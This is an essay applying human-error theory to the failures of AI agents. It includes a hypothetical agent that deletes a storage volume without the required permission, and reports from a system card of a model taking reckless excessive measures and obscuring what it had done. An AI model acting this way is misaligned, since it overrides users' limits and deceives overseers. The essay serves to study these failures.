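# Knowledge-based mistakes as the errors that remain in highly capable AI agents

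## Slips, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes

The psychologist James Reason based a widely used classification of human error on the difference between failing to do what one intended and carrying out a bad plan as intended. Slips and lapses occur in carrying out a sound plan. A slip is an action that departs from what the actor intended, and a lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. A rule-based mistake comes from applying a familiar solution where it does not fit, applying a bad one, or failing to apply a good one. A knowledge-based mistake is a wrong plan that someone works out in a novel situation, where no stored solution applies and their understanding is incomplete or false.

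Reason had in mind people such as pilots, nurses and nuclear plant operators. The same questions now arise about AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web service, and reading the results. As agents become more capable, they stop making some kinds of error, and it is an open question which kinds will remain. The remaining errors may increasingly be knowledge-based mistakes, in which an agent acts decisively on a wrong understanding of an unfamiliar system and nothing prompts it to check. Testing this requires sorting failures into Reason's classes, which is harder than the definitions suggest.

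Reason defines an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that misses its goal without the intervention of chance, according to Darby (2014) in *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*. A pedestrian hit by falling space debris has made no error, while a golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has still not played correctly. Reason became interested in the subject one afternoon in the early 1970s, when his cat howled for food while he was making tea and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. His plans to make tea and to feed the cat were both sound.

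### Rasmussen's three levels

Reason based his scheme on a framework by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had helped design a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits (Surfing Complexity, *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, 2026). Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) describes three levels at which a skilled person controls their behaviour.

At the skill level, a person forms an intention and smooth, automatic movements follow. Someone riding a bicycle, for example, usually cannot say how they do it. At the rule level, the person is in a familiar work situation and puts such routines in sequence using a stored rule or procedure, which may come from past success, a colleague's instructions or something like a recipe. People can generally report the rules they use. At the knowledge level, no rule is available, so the person has to formulate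 the goal explicitly, think of different plans, and test each against the goal, either by trying it out or by running it through a mental model, an internal representation of how the system works. An AI agent's equivalent of this mental model is its world model, which represents the behavior of the system it acts on.

The level someone is working at depends on how they use the information in front of them. Rasmussen illustrates this with a flowmeter. An operator who holds the needle at a set point with continuous small corrections is treating the reading as a signal. If the valve is shut, the needle is not where it should be, and the operator has learnt to recalibrate the meter when this happens, the reading is a sign, a cue for a stored action. If the needle is still wrong after recalibration, the operator has to work out what in the pipework could be causing it, perhaps a leak, and the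 reading has become a symbol, something to reason with. Signs are efficient, but they cannot be used to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. Surfing Complexity gives a software example in which an engineer takes in a spike on an error-rate graph quickly, whereas making sense of a service's error logs is laborious work with symbols.

The shift from signs to symbols is difficult, as Rasmussen shows with testimony from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant whose reactor core partly melted in 1979. One operator told Congress that he had attributed a high reading on the level gauge to excess water in the system. He was interpreting the gauge by the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had anticipated. Nobody had written a procedure for what was happening, and a colleague said the crew had been trying to determine which of several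 existing ones to follow.

### From routine action to reasoning

Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System, usually shortened to GEMS, arranges Rasmussen's levels in a sequence and ties an error type to each.

A person begins at the skill level, following a familiar routine and occasionally checking progress. According to Johnson's *GEMS*, a set of University of Glasgow lecture slides, each check covers whether the actions are going to plan and whether the plan will still achieve the outcome. Slips and lapses occur when the check fails or never happens. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, describes a Welsh bus driver who in 1982 took a double-decker along a route he normally drove with a single-decker. The bus struck a low railway bridge and six people died. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving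 a double-decker. Too much attention can also cause errors, as when someone stops after an interruption to work out where they were in a routine, judges wrongly, and repeats or skips a step.

If a check turns up a problem, the person moves to the rule level. They look at the local signs, match them to a familiar pattern and apply the solution that goes with it. If the solution works, they return to routine, and if it fails, they tend to try another rule. Johnson notes that people prefer even a wrong rule to the effort of reasoning through the problem. SKYbrary's *Generic Error-Modelling System (GEMS)* (2023), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, also describes people as reluctant to leave the rule level when their rules are not working.

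The person moves to the knowledge level, and works from a model of the system, only when no known rule fits the problem. Reason expects this to go badly at first. Trial and error is often the only way to find an answer, and he compares the errors to runway markers that show how far one can safely go.

His chapter illustrates all the types with prescriptions and doses:

- A physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 (a slip).
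- A nurse delivers a dose late (a lapse).
- A physician treating a patient with kidney problems uses the wrong formula to adjust the dose of an aminoglycoside, a type of antibiotic (a rule-based mistake).
- A junior doctor makes no adjustment at all, because he or she does not realise that kidney disease calls for one (a knowledge-based mistake).

The chapter also gives examples of rule-based mistakes. A family doctor who misses meningitis in a feverish child during a flu epidemic has misapplied a good rule. The technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster followed a bad rule, habitually bending old wires back instead of removing them. Failing to apply a good rule typically means departing from a standard operating procedure, which Reason concedes can be both an error and a violation (a deliberate departure from a rule or instruction). Elsewhere he distinguishes the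 two by cause, describing errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation (Reason, 1995, *Understanding adverse events*).

Reason also uses a few biases to explain why mistakes at both levels take recurring forms. Similarity bias pulls the answer towards whatever is most salient in the problem. Frequency bias pulls it towards what the person has done most often in that sort of context. The conscious workspace is small and overflows easily, a limit he calls bounded rationality. People also dislike mental effort, so they rely on fast automatic processing even when conditions demand slow, step-by-step thought. He sees a single principle behind all of these, which he calls under-specification. When something needed for correct performance is missing, such as attention, a memory or a piece of knowledge, the mind defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar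 and suited to the context, which he thinks is usually a sensible way to guess.

Some weaknesses are specific to the knowledge level. Rasmussen argued that because people can attend to only a few elements at once, they treat a web of causes as a chain and seldom go back to develop an alternative once they have started a line of reasoning. The weblog alephnaught's *Human Error* (2005) reproduces Reason's list from his 1990 book of the same name. The list includes confirmation bias, trouble with delayed feedback, neglect of whatever is out of sight, and overconfidence.

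### How often each type occurs

People usually quote figures of 61% of errors at the skill level, 27% at the rule level and 11% at the knowledge level. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024) gives these figures without a source, although it lists Reason's 1990 book as further reading. They are best taken as a rule of thumb. At least one experiment produced a similar pattern. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reports that when Allwood (1984) had sixteen people solve statistical problems while thinking aloud, 62% of their errors were in execution, 21% in solution method and 5% in higher-level mathematics.

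The order reverses when errors are counted per opportunity. SKYbrary explains that people perform far more routine actions than rule-based ones, and far more rule-based ones than novel ones, so any given novel task is the most likely to go wrong. To illustrate with invented totals, suppose someone makes about 100 errors, split as above, while performing 20,000 routine actions, applying a rule 900 times and facing 40 novel problems. The error rates are about 0.3% for routine actions (61 in 20,000), 3% for rules (27 in 900) and 28% for novel problems (11 in 40).

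More generally, if n is the number of opportunities for a given type of error and p is the chance of error at each, that type's share of all errors is n × p divided by the sum of n × p over all types. A type's share can therefore rise without p rising, because the actor meets more situations of that type or makes fewer errors of other types. Suppose slips became ten times rarer and nothing else changed. With the human figures, knowledge-based mistakes would rise from 11% to about 25% of all errors, although their number would stay the same. Rule-based mistakes would rise from 27% to about 61%, making them by far the largest class. For knowledge-based mistakes to become the largest class, rule-based mistakes would also have to become rarer, or novel situations more common.

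The mix of errors also depends a great deal on where one counts them. Rizzo and colleagues (1987) recorded 1,277 errors by people working with a database in a laboratory, and slips were the largest group. Alexander analysed incidents reported to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System and found mostly lapses and mistakes, with relatively few slips. She attributes this to pilots catching their slips before these lead to anything worth reporting. People find mistakes harder to notice than slips. Reports can also miss nearly all errors. An observational study of nurses giving medication, which Alexander summarises, extrapolated to some 51,000 errors a year, a period in which staff would have filed 36 reports. Anyone who infers the mix of agent errors from published incidents faces the same problem, because a mistyped command that the agent corrects on its next step will not be reported.

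### Novelty that nobody recognises

A confident wrong judgment in a novel situation is hard to classify in Reason's scheme, even though it sounds like a knowledge-based mistake. He says that slips happen when you know what you are doing, rule-based mistakes when you "think you know what you are doing", and knowledge-based mistakes when you meet something novel and are "not sure what you are doing". The judgment therefore combines the confidence of a rule-based mistake with the novelty of a knowledge-based one.

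Every move up the GEMS sequence depends on the person noticing something. Darby reports that mistakes of either kind arise only once the person realises there is a problem to solve, and according to SKYbrary, people shift to the knowledge level when they recognise that no stored rule fits. Someone who doesn't notice that a situation is new never makes that shift, so they apply the usual rule and feel as sure as usual. The operator at Three Mile Island who read his gauge by the emergency procedure seems to have been in roughly this position. Strictly, Reason classes such a case as a rule-based mistake, because the person applies a good rule but overlooks the signs that it doesn't fit.

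A person can also reach the same confidence by knowing that the system is new to them, working out an explanation, and then trusting it too much. Reason lists overconfidence at the knowledge level, so people may be unsure only at the start of such an episode. Rasmussen's remark that people seldom go back over a line of reasoning suggests how they lose that doubt.

Reason's examples do not settle where the boundary between rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes lies. His junior doctor presumably feels no uncertainty, because he or she does not know there is anything to be unsure about. The doctor could equally be said to have misapplied the rule for the standard dose. SKYbrary's example is ambiguous in the same way. A driver stuck in traffic takes another route through a familiar city and finds it closed by road works. SKYbrary attributes this to a poor model of the city's traffic, but taking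 a known detour looks very much like applying a stored rule.

The most workable test is probably to ask where the actor's false model of the system came from. If the actor carried it over from a familiar system, the mistake is rule-based, and a cue that this system is different would have helped. If the actor worked it out on the spot, the mistake is knowledge-based, and testing the model before acting on it would have helped. A looser convention counts any false model of an unfamiliar system as knowledge-based, whatever its origin. The claim that knowledge-based mistakes are what remains in capable agents is much easier to support under the looser convention, so it matters which convention a count of failures is based on.

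### The same loss on a test server

The same classes apply to AI agents. Suppose an engineer asks one to free disk space on a test server. The agent may delete temporary files, must leave the folder of benchmark results alone, and must ask before deleting any storage volume (a virtual disk). In every version below, the benchmark results are lost. Alexander, following the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, would say that the versions share a phenotype (the surface event) but differ in genotype (the underlying mechanism).

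The mistyped path is a slip. The agent names the temporary folder correctly in its notes, but its command leaves off the last part of the path and deletes the parent folder, along with the results inside.

As an example of a lapse, suppose the agent originally planned to spare the results folder. Many steps later, the harness (the software that passes observations to the model, stores its notes and executes its actions) compresses the early conversation into a summary that omits the instruction about the folder. The agent then clears every large folder it can find.

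The rule-based mistake comes from a habit learned on another platform. On the hosting service the agent knows best, a standard way to clean up is to delete the server and create a new one, because the attached volume survives. On the engineer's service, deleting a server also deletes its volume. The agent follows the standard recipe without asking for permission, because as far as it can tell, it is not deleting a volume. The error would instead be a slip if the agent had already written in its notes that this service deletes volumes along with servers, had planned around that, and had then issued the old command anyway. As with the Welsh bus driver, a strong habit would have intruded on a sound plan.

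Now suppose the agent has no recipe for any service like this one. It lists the server's storage and finds the main copy of the data and another labelled "replica". It infers that the replica is a one-way copy, which the service will rebuild when needed, and empties it to save space. But this service syncs changes in both directions, so emptying the replica also empties the main copy. This is a knowledge-based mistake in the strict sense, because the agent had no stored procedure to misapply and instead relied on a false theory it had built largely from a label. The theory may have looked quite convincing by the time the agent acted on it.

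Finally, the agent may write that it has to ask before deleting a volume, see that the engineer has not replied, and delete the volume anyway. This is a violation, which can happen even when the agent understands the platform perfectly.

A single incident can involve both a violation and a mistake. According to Darby, who draws on Reason, a slip at Chernobyl in 1986 left the reactor running at too low a power, and the operators then deliberately continued in breach of the safety procedures, partly because they did not really understand the reactor's physics. Similarly, an agent that breaks the rule about volumes because it wrongly believes that a backup exists has committed both a violation and a mistake, and an investigator who records only one of them will misjudge the mix of errors.

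### Where the analogy with attention fails

These labels describe what an agent did better than they explain it. Reason traces human slips to a limited supply of attention. Skilled people perform routines automatically while thinking about something else, which makes them prone to absent-minded errors. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this divide between automatic action and conscious thought. It produces a file path and a paragraph of planning by the same process, one word or word fragment at a time. Engineers use "attention" in a different sense, for the weighting of earlier text in computing the next fragment. Irrelevant text can still lead a model to make errors, though hardly because the model was thinking about something else.

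Memory also differs between humans and agents. Human intentions fade gradually, and a reminder often restores them. With an agent, the harness may delete an instruction from the input when it trims the history, so the model can no longer use it. Or the instruction may still be in the input but not affect what the agent does. Both failures look like forgetting from the outside, but they need different fixes.

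A more basic difficulty is that an agent's intentions are hard to establish. Reason's classification depends first on whether there was a prior intention and whether the actions went as planned. An investigator can ask a person about this, but for an agent has only the written reasoning and notes, which may be missing or may omit whatever produced the action. If the agent deletes the wrong folder without having stated a plan, the record doesn't show whether this was a slip or a mistake. It is also hard to tell what is novel to an agent. A technician can usually say which platforms they have worked on, but a model's training data is too large for anyone to survey by hand, and it may include the manual for a service that the agent handles as if it were unfamiliar.

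Under-specification seems to carry over best to AI agents. When a system trained on enormous quantities of text lacks a specific fact, it would probably fall back on whatever is frequent and fits the context, though because of its training and not to save effort. However, Rasmussen was already wary in 1983 of treating computer programs as theories of human thought. He argued that successful performance cannot validate such a model, and that only tests of its limits and error properties can. A single transcript in which an agent errs much as a tired technician would is therefore weak evidence that the two erred for the same reason.

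## The view that wrong models of unfamiliar systems are what remains

As agents become more capable, they may stop mistyping paths and dropping steps well before they stop misunderstanding systems that are new to them. The errors that remain would then mostly be wrong theories, like the one about the replica, and an agent would act on such a theory as smoothly as on a correct one.

Nobody seems to have stated this view in full. It is inferred from Reason's theory and from what people have observed in agents, though some programmers hold part of it. In a January 2026 post, annotated in *LLM Coding Notes*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents' mistakes had changed: "they are not simple syntax errors anymore, they are subtle conceptual errors". In a passage that atmoio quotes in *There is no skill in AI coding*, he says the most common kind is a model making a wrong assumption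 on the user's behalf and continuing without checking it. The software engineer Addy Osmani writes much the same in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, but he draws on Karpathy's post, so this is closer to one observation than two. The quoted passage contains no counts. Some of the assumptions Karpathy means are presumably about what the user wants, whereas this view is about how a system behaves.

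The case for the whole view rests on three mechanisms, and any of them could operate without the others.

### Immediate feedback removes some errors first

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best where a score is easy to compute. MindStudio, a vendor of agent-building software, says Karpathy argues that the training signal is strong for tasks such as coding and mathematics, where someone can run the output and check it. Judgement calls have no such clear test.

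On the test server, a mistyped path will often produce an error message within a second, but emptying the replica produces none. The command succeeds and frees disk space, and nobody notices the loss until someone opens the main copy. That may be weeks after the scoring program has given the attempt full marks, and training on that score would make the agent more likely to repeat the mistake.

Developers also learn from failures in use, but only from the ones they discover. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues silent failures in one working agent system, sorted by how each error went unnoticed. An incident enters the catalogue only after the operators complete a post-mortem, so any failure they have not yet noticed is missing from it.

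However, the distinction between quick and slow feedback does not match Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes. The recurring causes in that catalogue include brittle parsing of model output and copied code that suppresses error messages, and neither need involve misunderstanding an unfamiliar system. Reason's physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip whose harm appears late. Conversely, an agent that misunderstands a service may get an error message at its first request, and training can remove that mistake quickly. The mechanism makes wrong models more likely than slips to remain only to the extent that wrong models do their harm later. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

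### Better agents get less familiar work

People give harder jobs to those who have done well at easier ones. Anthropic used this point to explain how Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, could be the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk", as kenhuangus quotes from the model's system card (the document that describes its testing and risks). Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more remote places.

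The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, calls the analogy faulty because it treats AI risk as a matter of negotiated trust between an expert and a client. That may be a fair complaint about who accepts the risk, but the mechanism requires only that people assign less familiar work to agents that have proved reliable, whether or not they negotiated that trust.

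In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason similarly writes that the best people can make the worst errors, partly because they push the limits of existing practice by trying new techniques. He adds that they are often supervisors doing several things at once, so they are easily distracted. Distraction would produce slips rather than knowledge-based mistakes.

The mechanism matters only if agents also do worse on unfamiliar work, and Karpathy thinks they do. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, reproduced in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he agrees that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before". When asked why a model would wrongly add a standard component that it must have seen in published papers, he replies that it knows the component but does not fully know how to fit it to the assumptions of his repository. This is close to a wrong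 world model, and it arises even though every part of the job is familiar. However, the interview dates from 2025, and Karpathy thinks coding agents improved greatly in December of that year.

The incidents described in *Claude Mythos Preview system card* are weaker evidence for the mechanism than the analogy is. According to the card, they generally involved "reckless excessive measures" taken to complete a difficult task, and in rare cases earlier versions of the model seem to have obscured what they had done. Some of these look more like violations than honest errors. The incidents suggest that wider use brings rarer but worse failures, but they don't show that false beliefs about unfamiliar systems cause those failures.

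### Fluent execution carries a wrong plan further

An agent that makes small mistakes may discover a larger misunderstanding while fixing them. Suppose the agent that misunderstands the replica also gets the syntax of the delete command wrong. After receiving an error message, it checks the documentation, where it may read that the service syncs changes in both directions. A more fluent agent would get the command right the first time and wouldn't open the documentation.

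Fluency also lets an agent build more on a false premise before anyone checks its work. In a February 2026 comment quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy credited the newer models with the coherence and tenacity to "power through large and long tasks". Human checking may weaken at the same time, for two reasons given in Anthropic's text in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. People have an incentive to watch a capable model less closely because they can usefully grant it more autonomy. Such a model also often uses complex tools in ways that are less intuitive to an average user, so a casual look reveals less.

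All of this makes a wrong theory more likely to end in harm, though it doesn't make an agent more likely to form one. In a hypothetical case, an agent forms a wrong theory in 2% of unfamiliar tasks, and in half of those some obstacle stops it before it does harm, so 1% of the tasks end in harm. A better agent that forms half as many wrong theories but meets no obstacles also does harm in 1% of the tasks.

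### A rising share and a rising number

These mechanisms change different terms in the formula that gave the mix of human errors. In that formula, an error type's share is its n × p (the number of opportunities times the chance of error at each) divided by the sum of n × p over all types. Quick feedback lowers p for execution errors (slips and lapses) faster than it lowers p for wrong models. Less familiar work raises n for wrong models. Fluent execution raises p for wrong models, if p means the chance of a wrong theory that does harm.

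In an invented example that leaves out rule-based mistakes, an agent makes 90 execution errors and 10 wrong-model errors in 1,000 tasks. Its successor makes a twentieth as many execution errors and half as many wrong-model errors on the same work. People then give the successor three times as much unfamiliar work.

| | Execution errors per 1,000 tasks | Wrong-model errors per 1,000 tasks | Wrong-model share |
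|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Successor, same work | 4.5 | 5 | 53% |
| Successor, three times as much unfamiliar work | 4.5 | 15 | 77% |

Between the first row and the second, the number of wrong-model errors falls from 10 to 5, but their share of all errors rises fivefold. Anyone who looked only at the share would conclude that agents had become worse at understanding systems, when they had become better. The number rises only in the last step, from 5 to 15.

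Wrong-model errors become a larger share of all errors whenever execution errors fall by a larger factor than they do. The number of wrong-model errors rises only if unfamiliar work grows by a larger factor than the error rate on it falls. In this example, unfamiliar work would have to more than double. The first condition seems fairly easy to meet and the second much harder, since it depends on what people choose to delegate as well as on what the agent can do. Even in the last row, total errors are 19.5 per 1,000 tasks, about a fifth of the original 100.

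Putting rule-based mistakes back could change the picture. With the human figures, they took up most of the share that slips gave up.

### Human expertise seems to point the other way

People first work out an unfamiliar problem from first principles, then learn a rule for it, and with experience handle it by routine. More of an expert's work therefore runs at the skill level, so slips should make up a larger share of the expert's errors. If agents improved in the same way, their remaining errors would be slips.

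Accident data from aviation, where training is extensive, seem consistent with this view. *Human factors analysis of Australian aviation accidents* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), 2007) compared accidents in Australia and the United States using HFACS, a classification system based on Reason's work. Two American studies applied HFACS to narrower groups of pilots. *Human Error and General Aviation Accidents* (Wiegmann, Faaborg and colleagues, 2005) covered general aviation, which is mostly private, business and training flights. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) covered airlines and smaller commuter and air taxi operators. The percentages below are the proportion of accidents with at least one error of each kind, so one accident can count in both columns.

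| Accidents | Number | Skill-based errors | Decision errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1993–2002 | 1,404 | 84% | 33% | ATSB |
| United States, 1993–2002 | 13,700 | 77.3% | 29.2% | ATSB |
| US general aviation, 1990–2000 | 14,436 | 79.2% | 29.7% | Wiegmann and colleagues |
| US commuter and air taxi, 1990–2002 | 839 | 59.5% | 36.1% | Shappell and colleagues |
| US airlines, 1990–2002 | 181 | 42.5% | 39.2% | Shappell and colleagues |

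The first human error in an accident was usually a skill-based error, not a bad decision that clumsy flying then made worse. Wiegmann and colleagues found that the first error was skill-based in 61% of accidents and a decision error in 19%. ATSB's coders picked the act that made each Australian accident inevitable, which was a skill-based error in 75% of cases and a decision error in 20%.

The HFACS categories match Reason's only loosely. "Skill-based" errors in HFACS include poor technique as well as failures of attention and memory. The most frequent ones that Wiegmann and colleagues found were failures to control direction on the ground and to maintain airspeed, and some of these may have come from poor technique. "Decision errors" include both rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. The data therefore show that wrong plans of all kinds played a part in about a third of the accidents,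 but not how many of those plans came from reasoning about something new.

The differences between groups of pilots also undermine the simple story about expertise. General aviation pilots tend to fly less often and do less recurrent training than professionals, which Wiegmann and colleagues suggest is one reason so many of their errors are skill-based. Among airline crews, skill-based errors are only narrowly the most common kind. If the American rows are read as levels of expertise, skill-based errors fall by almost half from the lowest level to the highest while decision errors rise somewhat, roughly as one would expect from the view about agents.

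That reading needs caution because airlines also have at least two pilots in the cockpit, different aircraft and larger organisations, and 181 accidents is a small sample. Shappell and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between airlines and commuter operators only in skill-based errors. Changes over time do not support the view either. Between 1993 and 2002, the proportion of Australian accidents with a decision error fell, while the proportion with a skill-based error did not change significantly, and the ATSB could not say why.

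A more basic difference between pilots and agents is the work they do. Practice turns problem-solving into routine only if the same problems keep coming back, and aviation works hard to ensure that they do. Wiegmann and colleagues note that pilots have explicit procedures for virtually every phase of flight. If people keep moving capable agents to less familiar systems, the agents will not get that repetition. An agent that deploys the same service every day with good notes from earlier runs is much more like an airline pilot, and the view has little force in that case.

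### How far agents escape absent-mindedness

A defender of the view can also reply that human experts make slips because their routines have become automatic. A language model has no obvious counterpart to these automatic routines, so getting better at a routine task need not make it more prone to slips.

This reply removes one reason for expecting slips to persist. They may still persist, because absent-mindedness is not the only source of execution errors. Reason expects omissions to be the most common error, since a person can drop a step when forming the plan, storing the intention, carrying out the sequence or checking progress. Agents have some counterpart to each of these stages. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) likewise uses "cognitive errors" for failures such as overlooking a critical input, without assuming that an agent's cognition is human-like.

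Recent work on agents still describes many errors that resemble lapses. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a taxonomy based partly on records of failed runs, includes missed context, failure to follow instructions, and loops in which an agent repeats a step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, treats the build-up of context over long tasks as a bottleneck separate from planning and tool use. In the first-hand account *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026), a programmer complains that agents often forget to run existing tests after finishing a change, although without a stated plan it is hard to tell whether the agent forgot or never intended to run them. These sources show that lapse-like errors persist in 2026, but failure counts are needed to establish how common they are.

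Better tools may reduce some of these errors. Reason notes that most slips and lapses are, surprisingly, more common among the young, perhaps because older people rely more on lists and calendars. A harness can similarly keep a checklist for an agent. But longer tasks give an agent more instructions to lose track of and more steps to skip. If the harder work in the invented example also tripled the opportunities for execution errors, there would be 13.5 execution errors and 15 wrong-model errors, and the wrong-model share would stay at 53%. The share reaches 77% only if the unfamiliar part of the work grows while the opportunities for slips and lapses stay the same.

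## The view that what remains is inconsistency

A second view is that most of the errors that remain in capable agents will be erratic. Many agent failures already follow this pattern, where one attempt at a task goes wrong early, another goes wrong somewhere else, and a third succeeds. The agent that misread the "replica" label is different, because it would probably make the same mistake if the engineer restored the data and ran the task again.

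Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They expect that when extremely capable models fail on hard tasks, they will mostly act in ways that serve no consistent goal, rather than steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. Their example, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

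The idea goes back to a blog post by a co-author of the paper (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). The post describes humans as a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-undermining behaviour despite their intelligence. For the post, some people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by how far each behaves as if it had a single goal. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only eleven people did the ranking, and they judged the entities' general behaviour rather than their failures.

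The paper is about misaligned goals and doesn't use Reason's classes of error. It matters here because it raises the question of whether a wrong understanding of a system can account for errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Such variation in most of the remaining errors wouldn't rule out wrong understandings as their cause, even though a wrong understanding seems likely to produce steady errors in one direction. Seeing why requires a closer look at the measurements.

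### Bias and variance in a single test

Hägele and colleagues run the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one. (This is a statistical quantity, unrelated to the mental biases in Reason's account.) Variance is the spread of the individual results around their average. With squared errors, the two parts add up:

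error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency, calculated as variance divided by error. It ranges from 0, where every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, where the attempts share no systematic error.

Suppose a coding task has one unit test, an automatic check that the agent's code either passes (1) or fails (0), and the agent passes in 20% of attempts. Its average result is 0.2 and the correct result is 1, so the bias is 0.8 and bias² is 0.64. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.2.

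| Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The last column equals the first because an agent that succeeds with probability p has an error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is p. An agent that gets better at this test therefore becomes more error-incoherent whatever the cause of its failures, even if its results become no more erratic. The variance is 0.16 at success rates of both 20% and 80%, and error-incoherence rises only because bias² falls from 0.64 to 0.04.

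Across several tests, error-incoherence is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors, so it depends on more than the overall success rate. An agent that passes each of two tests half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5. An agent that always passes one test and always fails the other has the same overall success rate, but its error-incoherence is 0 because its result on each test never varies.

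### Longer attempts

The experiments, from summer 2025, used three frontier models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, as well as Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models attempted each question at least 30 times. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge) and a set of safety questions about topics such as self-preservation. On SWE-bench, agents used a command line to fix 500 real software issues, and unit tests scored the results.

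Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, or by how many actions an agent took, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with longer reasoning and more actions across all the tasks and frontier models. They call this their most robust finding.

The arithmetic of a single test can't explain most of this rise, because models generally did worse on the questions they reasoned about for longest, and a lower success rate should mean lower error-incoherence. One exception is o3-mini on SWE-bench, which solved more issues when it took more actions. Its error-incoherence also started lowest and rose most steeply, so arithmetic may account for part of that rise.

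In a second comparison, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those longer and those shorter than the median for that question. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. A difference in overall success can't explain this, so the longer attempts really are less consistent.

This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent, since a model may reason for longer because it is already switching between answers. Experiments with reasoning budgets, a setting that lets a model think for longer on every task, support this explanation. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused incoherence, larger budgets should have increased it.

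Two features of the scoring may also exaggerate the trend. On SWE-bench, an agent that reached its limit of 250 messages or one hour was scored as if it had changed nothing, which could add some all-or-nothing results to the long attempts. Hägele and colleagues also assume that every answer key is correct. When a key is wrong, a model that always answers correctly appears to have pure bias. Wrong keys would account for more of the measured error where real mistakes are rare, so error incoherence on easy questions could look lower than it is.

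The paper offers arguments for why long attempts might be erratic, but doesn't test them directly. The more concrete argument is that variance builds up over a sequence of steps unless something corrects it. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of going off course and not recovering, it goes off course in about 10% of 10-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks, at a point that varies from one attempt to the next. Many of these deviations would be slips and lapses, but an agent may also go off course by making a poor guess about an unfamiliar service and basing its later steps on that guess.

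The other argument is that language models are not naturally optimisers, since only a tiny fraction of all possible systems of their general kind steadily pursue a fixed objective. The LessWrong contributor RobertM rejects this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He borrows a reply from Claude Opus 4.5 that systems that produce grammatical English are an equally tiny fraction, yet training still produces them.

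### Larger models

The evidence on model size is weaker. Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, which they treat as a measure of difficulty. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on the easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers describe that trend as noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but on the hardest questions their variance fell more slowly than their bias. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also trended upwards with size in Gemma 3, another open model family, but not in Llama 3.

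The paper also reports on small models trained to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The authors infer that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. However, these models had at most 5 million parameters, and they always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from 4,096 starting points rather than from one agent doing the same task differently on different days.

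RobertM objects that the results on model size are mixed at best, noting that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. He also objects to the measure itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent although it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would score as coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the first model would still be in a much better position than one with a large bias. Another reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

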